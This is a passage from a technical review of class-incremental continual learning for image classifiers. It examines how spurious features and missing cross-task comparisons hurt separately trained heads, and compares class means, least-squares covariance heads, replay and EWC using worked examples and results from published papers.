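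which depends only on the differences between the scores. If we add the same vector $v$ to the weight vectors of all the task's classes, every score in the task changes by $v \cdot z$, and the probabilities, the training loss and the predictions within the task stay exactly the same. But the scores have changed relative to those of every other head.

In the version of the cat example without scaling, subtracting 1 from the fur weight of both "cat" and "car" lowers a cat picture's "cat" score from 5 to 3 and its "car" score from −5 to −7. The cat head still classifies every picture as it did before. But the cat picture's "dog" score is still 4, so the combined classifier now misclassifies it.

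The data of a single task cannot determine $v$. Ordinary gradient descent does not change the sum of a head's weight vectors, so $v$ depends on the starting weights. Two heads can therefore use the same features to separate the classes of their task and still differ in accuracy when they must choose among all the classes. A gap between accuracy within a task and accuracy over all the classes does not by itself show that a head selected the wrong features.

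One could check the selection directly by examining which features the heads give weight to, or by removing suspected features from the pictures, as other researchers have done with backgrounds. Lesort inferred the selection from accuracy alone. He also did not train a linear head on all classes at once and score it both ways, which would have measured the difference in difficulty with the same kind of classifier.

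"Bad feature selection" could mean that the head made an avoidable mistake, or only that its weights do not suit the whole sequence. In the cat example, the absence of a road is a good sign of a cat in the first task, and nothing in that task favours ears over fur. The head's weights are bad for the four-class problem because training never required it to score cat images higher for "cat" than for "dog". On the second reading, the lack of comparisons between tasks causes the problem, and reliance on local spurious features is one of the results.

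### Heads trained on all classes at once

An earlier paper on the same kind of classifier supports this reading. Lesort, George and Rish (2021), in *Continual learning in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the last layer separately by training different heads on frozen extractors. They distinguish three causes of falling accuracy:

- Weight modification: training on new classes changes the weights of old ones.
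- Interference: the weight vectors of similar classes compete because the head could not adjust them to each other.
- Projection drift: the extractor changes, so the same picture gets a different feature vector.

Lesort's later experiment uses a frozen extractor, which rules out projection drift, and frozen heads, which rule out weight modification. Only interference remains, which Lesort and colleagues attribute to the head having no access to past classes while it learns new ones.

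All the types of linear head tested could learn from domain-incremental sequences, in which every task contains all the classes. In class-incremental sequences, the ordinary linear head did badly and the choice of head mattered much more. The proposed explanation is that a head can coordinate its weight vectors when all the classes are present. Both kinds of sequence have incomplete data, but only the class-incremental ones lack comparisons between classes.

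Lesort later found a related result with Spurious CIFAR2, where reducing the variety of pictures in each task made little difference to accuracy. In the most extreme version, a task might show only cars as vehicles and only deer as non-vehicles, which should encourage features that work only for that pair. He attributes the small difference to replay, but plain fine-tuning, which stores no pictures, was also among the best methods at every level of variety. Both labels were present in every task, so the network could always compare them. This evidence is indirect because he trained the whole network, not only the head.

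Lesort and colleagues also trained heads on all the classes at once. In one version, called single masking, each picture updates only the weights of its correct class, so a picture of a dog raises the dog score but never lowers the cat score. They designed single masking to protect old classes when a head learns in sequence. With all the classes available at once, it shows what a head loses when it cannot learn from pictures of other classes.

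| Head, trained on all classes at once | CIFAR-10 | Core50 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.1% | 76.3% | 28.8% |
| Linear, single masking | 42.6% | 27.3% | 2.2% |
| Unit-length weights | 68.6% | 77.0% | 54.4% |
| Unit-length weights, single masking | 33.9% | 31.2% | 16.2% |
| Nearest class mean | 63.3% | 71.5% | 54.1% |

The features and training pictures are the same with and without masking, yet accuracy falls by more than 25 points in every case. The size of the fall is uncertain for the linear head on CIFAR-10 and Core50, where the standard deviation over eight runs was almost 30 points. An exception is a head that uses only the angle between features and weights, which did better with masking on Core50, at 63.4% compared with 53.9%. Single masking is more severe than training task by task, which lets a head compare the classes within each task.

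The table also indicates how good the frozen features are. On Core50, a linear head can reach about 76% when it trains on all 50 classes together, so the features contain information that separates the classes. On CUB-200, no head in the table exceeds 55%, and some errors are probably due to the extractor. The linear head's 28.8% on CUB-200 is probably due to poor training settings, because the same head reached 33.3% when trained on only 1,000 pictures.

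Normalising the weight vectors to unit length usually helped in the 2021 paper's class-incremental sequences, but not in Lesort's experiment a year later. The training procedures may explain the difference. In the earlier experiments, all the classes shared one head, so training could increase the weights and constants of the current classes and reduce those of past ones. At the end of a CIFAR-10 sequence, the last two classes had clearly larger weight vectors and constants than the rest. When each task has its own head and the old heads stay frozen, training cannot create this imbalance, so normalisation has less to correct.

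### Tests on newer models

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between known and unknown tasks in *Distribution-Conditioned Task Routing for Class-Incremental Learning*, using a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For each task, they trained a new head and a LoRA update, a small addition to the extractor's weights, and then froze both. The updates accumulated, so the extractor kept changing and the features of old pictures could still drift.

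Across five datasets split into 10 or 20 tasks, the final model's accuracy when choosing among all the classes ranged from 54.1% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, to 84.3% on CIFAR-100. Telling the model which task each picture belonged to corrected about 80% of its errors on average. Most of the errors were therefore confusions between classes from different tasks.

Some of this improvement comes from having fewer classes to choose from. On CUB-200, for example, knowing the task reduces the choice from 200 classes to 10. But this does not explain all of the gap, because some of the errors were avoidable with the features the model already had. Xu and colleagues adjusted the heads' scores using stored statistics about each task's features, without retraining anything, and accuracy on CUB-200 rose from 73.6% to 84.4%. Accuracy also rose by 6.4 points on OmniBenchmark, a large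 and varied image collection, and by 3.6 to 6.0 points on the other three datasets.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the heads merely produce scores on different scales. For each head, they took the highest score it gave to each of its own training pictures and calculated the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of these scores. They then replaced the head's highest score on a test picture, $s_t$, with

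$$\frac{s_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} .$$

This corrects differences in scale and offset that unit-length weights leave in place. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.79 to +0.35 points, with no consistent improvement.

In the cat example, the cat picture scores −1.0 with the cat head and +0.5 with the dog head after standardisation, so the classifier still labels it a dog. The correction uses only pictures from a head's own task, which don't show how the head will respond to other classes. As Lesort's account implies, the problem lies in the directions of the weight vectors as well as their scale.

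To find out which directions were responsible, Xu and colleagues divided each feature vector into two parts. The first lies in the main directions in which a task's training pictures vary, which together account for at least 75% of their variance, and the second is the remainder. The remainder generally raised a head's score on pictures from other tasks, but contributed little to the score or lowered it on pictures from the head's own task. Heads thus tend to respond to unfamiliar pictures partly through features that hardly varied in their own training data.

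The features in the remainder differ somewhat from those Lesort described. A local spurious feature, like the road in the cat example, varies strongly within the task and predicts the label there. The features in the remainder vary little within the task, so training does little to correct their weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' theorem describes the extreme case, in which a feature does not vary at all and its weight never changes. The result is therefore more direct evidence for missing comparisons than for the selection of a misleading feature. The two can occur together, and Xu and colleagues measured average contributions without identifying what the features represent.

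### An apparent counterexample from dermatology

Elkhayat, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) reported very different results in *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification*. They used frozen extractors pretrained on skin images, trained a small neural network as a separate head for each task, and classified each picture by taking the class with the highest probability across all the heads. This did much better than class means, although it should do worse if separately trained heads are hard to combine. On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions, the heads reached 92.3% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) with the extractor PanDerm, compared with 58.0% for class means.

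The reported forgetting casts doubt on this comparison. Elkhayat and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop from the best to the final accuracy on a task, and found exactly zero for both extractors on all three datasets. Frozen heads guarantee zero forgetting if the classifier chooses only among the classes within a task. But if it chooses among all the classes, it will normally mistake at least a few pictures of old classes for each new one, and accuracy on the earlier tasks will fall.

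Another sign that the separate heads may have been scored within tasks is that they did better than a reference method that trains a whole model for each task and knows which task a test picture comes from (88.4%). The extractors had seen far more skin images, which could also explain the difference. The result contradicts Lesort's only if the scoring covered all the classes.

### When the extractor lacks the feature

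Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) came closer to inspecting the features themselves in *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning*. They studied DER, which trains a new extractor for each task, freezes the old ones and feeds the features from all the extractors to a single classifier. They argue that an effect like gradient starvation makes each extractor learn only what its own task requires.

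Zhang and colleagues trained DER on CUB-200 and used Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps of the regions that influenced a prediction. For similar birds from successive tasks, the heat maps concentrated on a few small regions, which covered different parts of the body in different tasks. They then grouped the old classes by their similarity to the new ones. The more similar an old class was to the new ones, the more often the model mistook its birds for new ones.

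We would expect these errors if the extractor had learned, for example, only the beaks of birds that a later task requires it to distinguish by their wings. But a classifier trained on all the species at once also has more difficulty separating similar ones, so the errors alone do not establish the cause. The heat maps show which regions the model used, but not whether it used their shape, colour or texture.

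The missing feature is also harder to recover in DER than in Lesort's experiment. If a DER extractor hasn't learned to represent the wing before it is frozen, it never will, and only a later extractor can supply that information. A general pretrained extractor may already represent both beak and wing. If it does, the head can learn to use the wing as soon as it has information about both species at the same time.

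## Class means, covariance statistics and replay as remedies

If cats arrive in one task and dogs in a later one, a head that learns from one task at a time never compares them. To compare them, the learner has to keep some information about cats. It can keep the average of their features, sums of products of their features, or some of the pictures.

### One average per class

The nearest-class-mean classifier, which Lesort used as a control, picks the class with the closest average feature vector, so it needs to store only that average, $\mu_k$, for each class. When a training picture of class $k$ with features $z$ arrives, the count $n_k$ goes up by one and the average becomes

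$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \frac{z - \mu_k}{n_k} .$$

According to *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024), the first major use of this rule in continual learning was iCaRL, which computed the averages from stored pictures. With a frozen extractor, the learner can discard each picture after using it to update the average.

Comparing squared distances is equivalent to using a linear head with the scores

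$$s_k = \mu_k \cdot z - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2 .$$

In the earlier example with cats and cars in one task and dogs and trucks in another, the weights for "cat" are therefore fur 2, cat ears 1 and zero for everything else, including the road. When the head compares "cat" with "dog", the two fur weights cancel and only the ear weights affect the result. The cat with thicker fur, which the separately trained heads misclassified as a dog, is at a distance of 1 from the cat average and 1.73 from the dog average.

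In *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the rule on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with a frozen ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. They reported a final accuracy of 88.5%. An ordinary linear head trained in sequence on frozen features scored 17.7%, partly because later tasks overwrote its weights. Five replay methods that started from the same pretrained model and stored 50 images per class scored between 81.4% and 83.9%.

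The 88.5% is probably too high. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) quotes 83.7% from the 2023 version of Janson and colleagues' paper and reports 83.4% from its own experiments. With those figures, class means roughly match the replay methods instead of clearly beating them. That is still a strong result for a head that stores one vector per class.

### Adding products of features

A classifier that uses only class means weights every direction in feature space equally. If pictures of the same class vary widely in one direction, a difference between two class means in that direction is weak evidence of a picture's class. Covariance methods measure this variation and correct for it.

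McDonnell and colleagues do this with least squares. They look for the weights $W$, one column per class, with which each picture scores close to 1 for its own class and close to 0 for the others:

$$\min_W \ \sum_i \lVert W^{\top} h_i - y_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

Here $h_i$ is the feature vector of picture $i$, and $y_i$ has a 1 in the position of the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Setting the gradient to zero gives

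$$W = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} C, \qquad G = \sum_i h_i h_i^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum_i h_i y_i^{\top} .$$

Each column of $C$ is the sum of one class's feature vectors. Each entry of $G$ is the product of two features, summed over all pictures. After each task, the learner adds the new pictures' contributions to both sums, discards the pictures and solves for $W$ again. For a given $\lambda$, the result is exactly the head that least squares would produce from all the data at once, whatever the order of the tasks. Logistic regression has no fixed-size summary of the data that would allow this. McDonnell and colleagues select $\lambda$ using a fifth of the current task's data, so that choice still depends on a single task.

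In the example with cats and cars, a very small $\lambda$ gives "cat" a weight of 0.4 on fur and 0.2 on cat ears after the first task, so a dog would score 0.8 as a cat. After the second task, which contains dogs and trucks but no cats, the weights for "cat" are 0.22 on fur, 0.56 on cat ears and −0.44 on dog ears, and a dog scores zero. The dogs corrected the weights for "cat" by changing $G$.

The preprint *SPARCL* (Hartley, Surio and colleagues, 2026) calls such changes "spectral interference" and treats them as the main form of forgetting in least-squares heads. Its method freezes the old classes' weights in the directions where the features vary most. In the cat example, however, the change was a necessary correction to the head. Freezing may still help by limiting overfitting, but the reported gains over the best earlier method are small, at 0.4 to 0.9 points on four datasets. Methods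 that protect old weights also call for caution because, as Lesort points out, they protect weights that rely on spurious features.

### Random projections

McDonnell and colleagues also expand the features before computing the sums. They multiply the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get 10,000 new ones, then apply a nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The new features respond to combinations of the old ones that a linear head could not otherwise use. Without the nonlinear step, the extra features brought no improvement.

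In some experiments they adapted the extractor to the first task by training a small number of added parameters, then froze it. The table shows final accuracy over all classes. The last column is for an ordinary linear probe trained on every class at once, without random projections.

| Dataset | Class means | Least squares | With random projection | Also adapted on first task | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
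| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 87.0% | 89.0% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 77.9% | 72.0% |
| CUB-200 | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.7% |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.1% | 73.1% | 78.2% | 79.9% | 78.5% |
| Stanford Cars | 37.7% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 77.5% | 51.7% |

The gain from least squares is largest on Stanford Cars, where the classes are car models. Pictures of the same car model probably differ more in colour and viewing angle than two similar models differ from each other. The linear probe did worse than least squares on the same Stanford Cars features, so it is not an upper limit on what a head can do. Its training probably stopped well short of the best weights.

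McDonnell and colleagues found that with a fully frozen extractor, final accuracy was almost the same however they assigned the classes to tasks. Adapting the extractor makes accuracy depend on the first task. With one adaptation method, accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 79.9% with five tasks to 74.5% with twenty, because the first task then had fewer classes to learn from.

### Memory

For 100 classes and 768 features, with four bytes per number, the storage works out as follows:

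| What the learner stores | Size | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.3 MB | Number of classes |
| $G$ and $C$ for the original features | 2.7 MB | Number of classes ($C$ only) |
| $G$ and $C$ for 10,000 random features | 404 MB | Number of classes ($C$ only) |
| 50 CIFAR-100 pictures per class | 15 MB | Number of classes |
| 50 uncompressed pictures of 224×224 pixels per class | 753 MB | Number of classes |

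Almost all the memory for random features goes to $G$, whose size grows with the square of the number of features. *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (Voss, Hale and colleagues, 2026, preprint) stores the diagonal of $G$ exactly and approximates the rest. It reports that this cuts storage by 91% and keeps accuracy within 0.09 points of the full matrix. Without the exact diagonal, the approximation removed 20% to 33% of the typical feature's recorded variance over ten tasks, and a head that underestimates how much a feature varies will give it too much weight.

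The accumulated sums are valid only while the extractor stays the same, but a frozen extractor cannot adapt to new tasks, a dilemma described in *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026). *DuoCL* (2026) updates the extractor periodically and then has to convert the old sums to match the new features.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) achieves some of the best recent results with a frozen extractor. It also adapts the extractor on the first task and then freezes it. It whitens the class averages, moves them further apart, and uses least squares on random features to map each image towards its class's new position.

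These mapped features change as new classes arrive, so a final head trained on earlier features would become outdated. After each task, Momeni and colleagues therefore generate 100 artificial feature vectors per class from a normal distribution with that class's mean and a covariance matrix shared by all classes. They then train the final head on the vectors from all classes together, a form of replay that stores no images. For 200 classes, the method stores about 107 million numbers.

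The extractor was DINOv2, chosen partly because it was trained without labels and so had not been taught the test classes. The table shows final accuracy after ten tasks. SLDA multiplies by the inverse of a covariance matrix but does not use random features.

| Dataset | Class means | SLDA | RanPAC | AnaCP | Linear probe on all data | Fine-tuning on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.2% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 93.4% |
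| ImageNet-R | 75.1% | 77.3% | 84.4% | 86.6% | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| CUB-200 | 86.9% | 89.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 83.2% | 82.7% | 84.7% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 55.4% | 87.2% | 87.5% | 90.7% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

On every dataset, AnaCP either exceeded fine-tuning on all the data or came within about two points of it. With MoCo-v3, a weaker extractor, it fell 6.2 points short on ImageNet-R. The covariance matrix mattered even more with MoCo-v3. On Stanford Cars, class means scored 19.8% and SLDA scored 69.7% with the same frozen features.

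Giving AnaCP each picture's task label raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 92.2% to about 97%. A model fine-tuned on all the classes together reached only 93.4%, so most of the gap between 92.2% and 97% seems to come from the greater difficulty of choosing among all 100 classes, and little from missing comparisons between tasks.

Freezing the extractor gives the best accuracy on only some datasets. In *CIFNet* (2025), a method that kept training a pretrained extractor had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-100, while closed-form heads on frozen extractors led on ImageNet-100 and CORe50, a dataset of household objects.

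### Ordinary spurious features can survive

Suppose a label $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often. The extractor outputs a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature equals $y$ plus noise with variance 0.25. The spurious feature is $5a$, where $a$ is +1 or −1 and equals $y$ in 90% of training examples. All the training data is available, so no comparisons are missing.

The average of the spurious feature in the positive class is $5 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 4$. The class means are therefore (1, 4) and (−1, −4), and the class-mean head weights the features in the direction (1, 4). A conflicting example from the positive class, with features (1, −5), scores

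$$1 \times 1 + 4 \times (-5) = -19 ,$$

so the head gets it badly wrong. Because the spurious feature is so large, the head would make this mistake whenever $a$ agreed with $y$ more than 52% of the time.

A covariance method divides each weight by the feature's variance within a class. This variance is 0.25 for the core feature and $25 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 9$ for the spurious one. The weights become

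$$\left( \frac{1}{0.25},\ \frac{4}{9} \right) \approx (4,\ 0.44),$$

and the conflicting example scores about +1.8, which is right. Least squares with $G$ gives the same direction here when $\lambda$ is negligible, because the classes are equally common and their means are opposite.

If $a$ agrees with $y$ 99% of the time, however, the spurious feature has a mean of 4.9 and a within-class variance of 0.99. The weights are then about (4, 4.9), and the conflicting example scores about −21. With this much noise, the core feature has the correct sign in 97.7% of examples, so the spurious feature predicts the training labels better.

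More generally, if $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the core feature's noise and $c$ is the correlation between $a$ and $y$, the conflicting example scores

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} - \frac{c}{1 - c^2} .$$

The score no longer depends on the size of the spurious feature. Whitening the features for a linear probe has much the same effect. With a noise variance of 0.25 in the core feature, the score becomes negative once agreement exceeds about 94%. A more precise core feature helps, as in the earlier example with birds and backgrounds. With a noise variance of 0.03, the score would be positive even at 99% agreement.

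The outcome is different if the correlation reverses between tasks, as with Lesort's blue and yellow vehicles. Suppose $a$ agrees with $y$ in 90% of the examples in the first task and 10% of the examples in an equally large second task. Over both tasks, the spurious feature then averages zero in each class, so the class-mean and covariance heads both give it a weight of zero.

Pooling the data does little to help rare examples, because each example counts equally in the sums. CDDB-Hard, a benchmark for distinguishing real from generated images, has five tasks with images from different sources. The last source supplies only 260 of the 16,068 training images. McDonnell and colleagues' final accuracy on images from that source was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Rarity may not be the only cause, since those images may also be harder to classify.

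### How replay restores comparisons

Replay trains the head by gradient descent on the summed loss for new and stored examples, and that loss compares all the classes seen so far. In the cat example, a stored cat and a new dog differ only in their ears, so the head can separate them only by giving weight to ears. Lesort calls replay an excellent solution to local spurious features for this reason, although his class-incremental experiment did not test it.

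If the extractor is frozen, the replay buffer can store feature vectors instead of images. A vector of 768 numbers takes up about 3 kB, one forty-ninth of the space needed for an uncompressed 224×224-pixel image. Storing images lets the learner recompute their features if the extractor changes.

That advantage matters when the pretrained features do not suit the tasks. Janson and colleagues tested a sequence of five datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, letters and clothing. Class means scored 79.8%, while four of the five ordinary replay methods scored between 84.3% and 86.1%. Training on all the data at once gave 93.9%.

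### Limits of replay

Lesort points out that replay requires more computation as the number of tasks grows. If each old task gets as much training as the new one, the tenth task takes ten times as much training as the first. Ten tasks then require 55 units of training instead of 10, and 100 tasks require 5,050 instead of 100. Keeping the total amount of replay constant for each new task avoids this growth, but each old task then gets a shrinking share. Least squares adds each picture to its sums only once, but it must also solve for $W$ after each task. This took McDonnell and colleagues about a minute on an ordinary processor with 10,000 random features.

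A small buffer may contain no counterexamples. Only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds in the Waterbirds training set appear on land, so a random sample of 20 waterbirds has about a 35% chance of including none of them. If counterexamples make up 1% of a class, a random sample of 100 pictures still has a 37% chance of including none. Even a buffer that contains a few may not help much, because a head with many features can memorise them. Balancing the buffer by group makes counterexamples more common but requires group labels.

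Replay also cannot reveal that a cue is spurious if the cue stays constant across all tasks. If every car in the sequence is red and every bike is white, even training on all the pictures at once provides no evidence for using shape rather than colour, and replay can do no better. The same limit applies to class means and to $G$ and $C$.

Even with replay, a classifier may still rely on a cue that changes between tasks, as it did with the coloured squares in Lesort's experiments at full correlation. This is probably because a network can learn a separate colour rule for each task. As long as the rules do not contradict one another, they fit both the stored pictures and the new ones.

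### Matching the remedy to the failure

The choice depends on whether the features, the comparisons between classes or the counterexamples are missing.

| Failure | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|
| The features suit all the classes, but the head never compared classes from different tasks | Least squares with $G$ and $C$, or class means if memory is very limited |
| The extractor does not represent what later tasks need | Replay of stored pictures while the extractor trains |
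| A spurious feature is large but often disagrees with the label | Covariance methods; class means are especially vulnerable |
| A spurious feature nearly always agrees with the label | Group-balanced training data |
| A cue agrees with the label in every example of every task | New data with counterexamples, or an extractor that does not respond to the cue |

Covariance methods can also use group labels without storing images. The learner would keep separate sums $G_g$ and $C_g$ for each group $g$ and divide each by the group's size before adding them. In the example with 99% agreement, this would make the average of the spurious feature zero in each class, and the head would give it no weight. With 768 features, each extra copy of $G$ takes only 2.4 MB. The method does need some examples from every group.

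## How biased tasks affect earlier and later tasks

A spurious feature in one task's training data can also worsen predictions on other tasks, even when their own data are balanced. Researchers call this bias transfer. The transfer is forward when a biased task affects a later task and backward when it affects an earlier one.

### Protecting the wrong weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method against forgetting, penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. On a new task with loss $L_{\text{new}}$, the model minimises

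$$L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (w_i - w_i^{*})^2 ,$$

where $w_i^{*}$ is the weight's value after the old task and $F_i$ is its importance. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task are to that weight. Lesort points out that if the model solved the old task with a spurious feature, the weights that read this feature get a high importance. The penalty then resists the correction that the model needs.

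For example, suppose that an extractor outputs +1 for a car and −1 for a bike, and a colour feature of +2 for red and −2 for white. In the first task all cars are red and all bikes are white. The smallest weights that fit this task exactly are 0.2 on shape and 0.4 on colour. In the second task both vehicles come in both colours equally often. With half the squared error as the loss, the importances are 1 for shape and 4 for colour, and after the second task a white car scores

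$$\frac{1 - 0.6\lambda}{1 + \lambda} .$$

Without the penalty, a white car scores 1, which is correct. With $\lambda = 3$ it scores −0.2, so the model still classifies it as a bike after training on balanced data. A red car scores 1 for every value of $\lambda$, so the correction would not have hurt performance on the first task. The penalty limited the correction because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, although only the weights' combined effect on the score matters.

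Correcting a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature often makes it less accurate on earlier data. In the earlier example with birds and backgrounds, a head that stopped relying on the background did worse on data like the original training set. Many continual-learning methods treat any increase in the loss on past tasks as harm. They look for interference, which occurs when the loss gradients of an old and a new example have a negative dot product, so that a small step to reduce the loss on the new example increases it on the old one. Lesort argues that the loss on past tasks may have to rise for a while before the model reaches a better solution, and that avoiding interference can then be counterproductive. He adds that deliberate forgetting, such as resetting some weights, can help a model escape a solution based on a spurious feature. He did not test EWC or similar methods.

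*Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath et al., 2024) studies sequences in which the misleading cue may change between tasks. Its theory predicts that for many such sequences, a model can easily ignore the cues when it trains on all the tasks together, but has far more difficulty when it learns the tasks one by one.

### Detecting features that do not last

Changing cues might also help a learner, because a feature whose relation to the label keeps changing is probably spurious. Javed, White and Bengio (2020) use this idea in *Learning Causal Models Online*. They call a binary feature $f_i$ spurious if $\mathbb{E}[y \mid f_i = 1]$, the average label when the feature is present, changes over time. A head that always learns from the newest examples follows these changes, so its weight on a spurious feature never settles. Their method keeps a running estimate of each weight's variance and gradually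 switches off features with above-average variance.

The new method was tested on telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. During training, the colour of a digit agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, switching between the two about every 10,000 steps. At test it agreed only 10% of the time. The head received the digit and the colour as ready-made features. An ordinary head reached 85% accuracy under the training conditions and 10% at test. With the new method, accuracy was 75% in both, the most a head can reach from the digit alone when a quarter of the labels are wrong.

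The method depends on the order of the data. When Javed and colleagues shuffled the examples by drawing them from a replay buffer of 500,000, the variance no longer showed that colour was spurious. Replay therefore restores comparisons between tasks but hides the changes that this method relies on.

A cue also goes undetected if its correlation never changes. In a version that used images instead of ready-made features, test accuracy was 68.7% when the colour correlation varied, but 14.0% when it stayed at 85%. This version searched for features by randomly changing the network. To speed up the search, it used the true colour correlation, which a real learner would not know.

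The opposite error is to discard a useful feature. Lesort notes that learners can safely ignore features that do not last only if the core features are visible in every task. This condition can fail in his Spurious CIFAR2 data, where horses count as means of transportation. Suppose one task contains only horses and birds, and the next only cars and deer. Four legs indicate transportation in the first task and the other class in the second. Over the whole dataset, four legs are a useful sign of the other class, since cats, dogs, deer and frogs all have them. But the weight on this feature would reverse between the two tasks, so the method could switch it off.

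### Measuring bias transfer

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, measured how a biased task affects the others. They used three datasets:

- CIFAR-100, split into tasks of ten classes. In each task, half the classes appeared mostly in colour and half mostly in greyscale. At test, the model knew which task a picture came from.
- CelebA, with the same two classes, young and old, in every task and gender as the spurious attribute. The tasks differed in other facial attributes, such as whether people were smiling.
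- ImageNet-100, a class-incremental sequence in which the cue was a watermark. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons have one, so a task was biased if it included the class "carton".

The experiments on CIFAR-100 and CelebA use seven bias levels. At level 0 the cue is unrelated to the class, and at level 6 it matches the class in 99% of training pictures.

To measure a model's bias, they switched the cue in each test picture $x$ that the model $h$ had classified correctly, for example by turning a colour picture grey. The bias-flipped misclassification rate (BMR) is the share of these pictures that the model then gets wrong:

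$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\#\{x : h(x) = y,\ h(x^{*}) \ne y\}}{\#\{x : h(x) = y\}} ,$$

where $x^{*}$ is the altered picture. It resembles the test in which Ghosal and colleagues swapped the backgrounds of birds. An unbiased model can also have a BMR above zero, because it may simply be worse at recognising grey pictures, so the useful comparison is between two models with the same later training. On CelebA there was no simple way to switch a person's gender in a picture. Lee and colleagues instead measured the difference in accuracy between men and women within each class.

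They compared plain fine-tuning with methods such as EWC, replay and Learning without Forgetting (LWF), which trains the new model to reproduce the old model's outputs. They varied each method's settings to favour either stability (keeping what the model has learned) or plasticity (learning new tasks well).

### Forward and backward transfer

Forward transfer was usually stronger when a method favoured stability. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2024), the conference version of the same work, reports that with fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the BMR on an unbiased second task was 11.5% after a first task at bias level 6 and 10.7% after an unbiased first task. This gap is small, but it was larger with methods that protect old knowledge and mostly widened as they put more weight on stability. Accuracy on the second task was similar in both cases,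 so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the gap.

Backward transfer showed the opposite pattern. A biased second task harmed predictions on the first task most under fine-tuning, and under the other methods, the harm increased with plasticity. PackNet had no backward transfer because it reserves separate weights for each task, so later training does not change its predictions on earlier tasks.

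Lee and colleagues also compared the features that EWC-trained networks produced for the colour and grey versions of the same pictures. These features differed more when the first task was more biased and when EWC protected that task's weights more strongly. The bias therefore affected the extractor as well as the head.

Bias from the first of ten tasks could persist through the nine unbiased ones that followed. In a sequence of five tasks, the BMR on the last task rose with the number of biased tasks before it, so bias of the same kind accumulated. Different kinds could also accumulate. After one task in which age correlated with gender and another in which it correlated with smiling, the model mostly showed more of both biases on a third, balanced task. The smiling bias was sometimes stronger at intermediate stability than at the highest stability, probably because a very stable model learns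 little from the second task, including its bias.

### Exceptions

On CelebA, fine-tuning showed no forward transfer in the 2023 experiments, so training on the second task apparently erased the gender bias. Forgetting can be useful, as Lesort argued, although it did not completely remove the bias on the other two datasets.

With a replay buffer holding a tenth of the first task, adding a watermark changed 29.4% of the correct predictions on that task whether or not the second task contained cartons, which seemed to show no backward transfer. But when the second task included cartons, 5.7% of the predictions changed to "carton", and fewer changed to other new classes (21.6% instead of 28.1%). Class-incremental models tend to favour new classes, so a watermark easily changes the prediction for an old picture to one of them, even if the model has never seen a carton. In the 2024 version, Lee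 and colleagues replaced the watermark with random noise, whose frequency they could control, and did observe backward transfer.

### Tasks with opposite biases

Replay should help when two tasks have opposite biases, because the cue no longer predicts the label once their data are mixed. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2024 with CelebA and a maximum-size replay buffer. In the first task, most young people were women and most old people were men. In the second, the reverse was true.

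When the pictures in the two tasks were otherwise similar, the difference in accuracy between men and women was 3.5 percentage points on the first task and 3.2 on the second. When everyone in the first task had a closed mouth and everyone in the second had an open one, the differences were 63.2 and 44.5 points. The network had learned to use gender in opposite ways depending on the mouth. It misclassified 163 of 250 old women with closed mouths as young, and 158 of 250 young women with open mouths as old.

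The paper reports accuracies of 95.5% and 89.0% for the model with the large gender differences, compared with 79.3% and 75.9% for the other model. Those figures probably come from data as skewed as the training data. The published counts for 1,000 balanced test faces per task give accuracies of only 64.6% and 67.2%.

These results support the earlier explanation that replay failed to solve Lesort's tasks with coloured squares because the network learned a separate rule for each task.

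### Retraining the head on a balanced buffer

Correcting the bias after each task can make the model forget more of what it learned from earlier tasks. When Lee and colleagues applied GroupDRO after a biased second task on CIFAR-100, bias on that task fell, but accuracy on the first task dropped sharply.

Their remedy, Group-class Balanced Greedy Sampling (BGS), applies the idea of Deep Feature Reweighting to all tasks together. While the model learns with any existing method, BGS fills a buffer with equal numbers of images from every combination of class and group. When the buffer is full and an image from a rarer combination arrives, BGS deletes an image from the combination with the most images in the buffer. After the last task, it freezes the extractor and retrains the head on the buffer.

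The table shows results from the 2024 version, averaged over all tasks. Bias is measured by the BMR, except for CelebA, where it is the difference in accuracy between men and women. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair. iCaRL and EEIL are replay methods for class-incremental learning.

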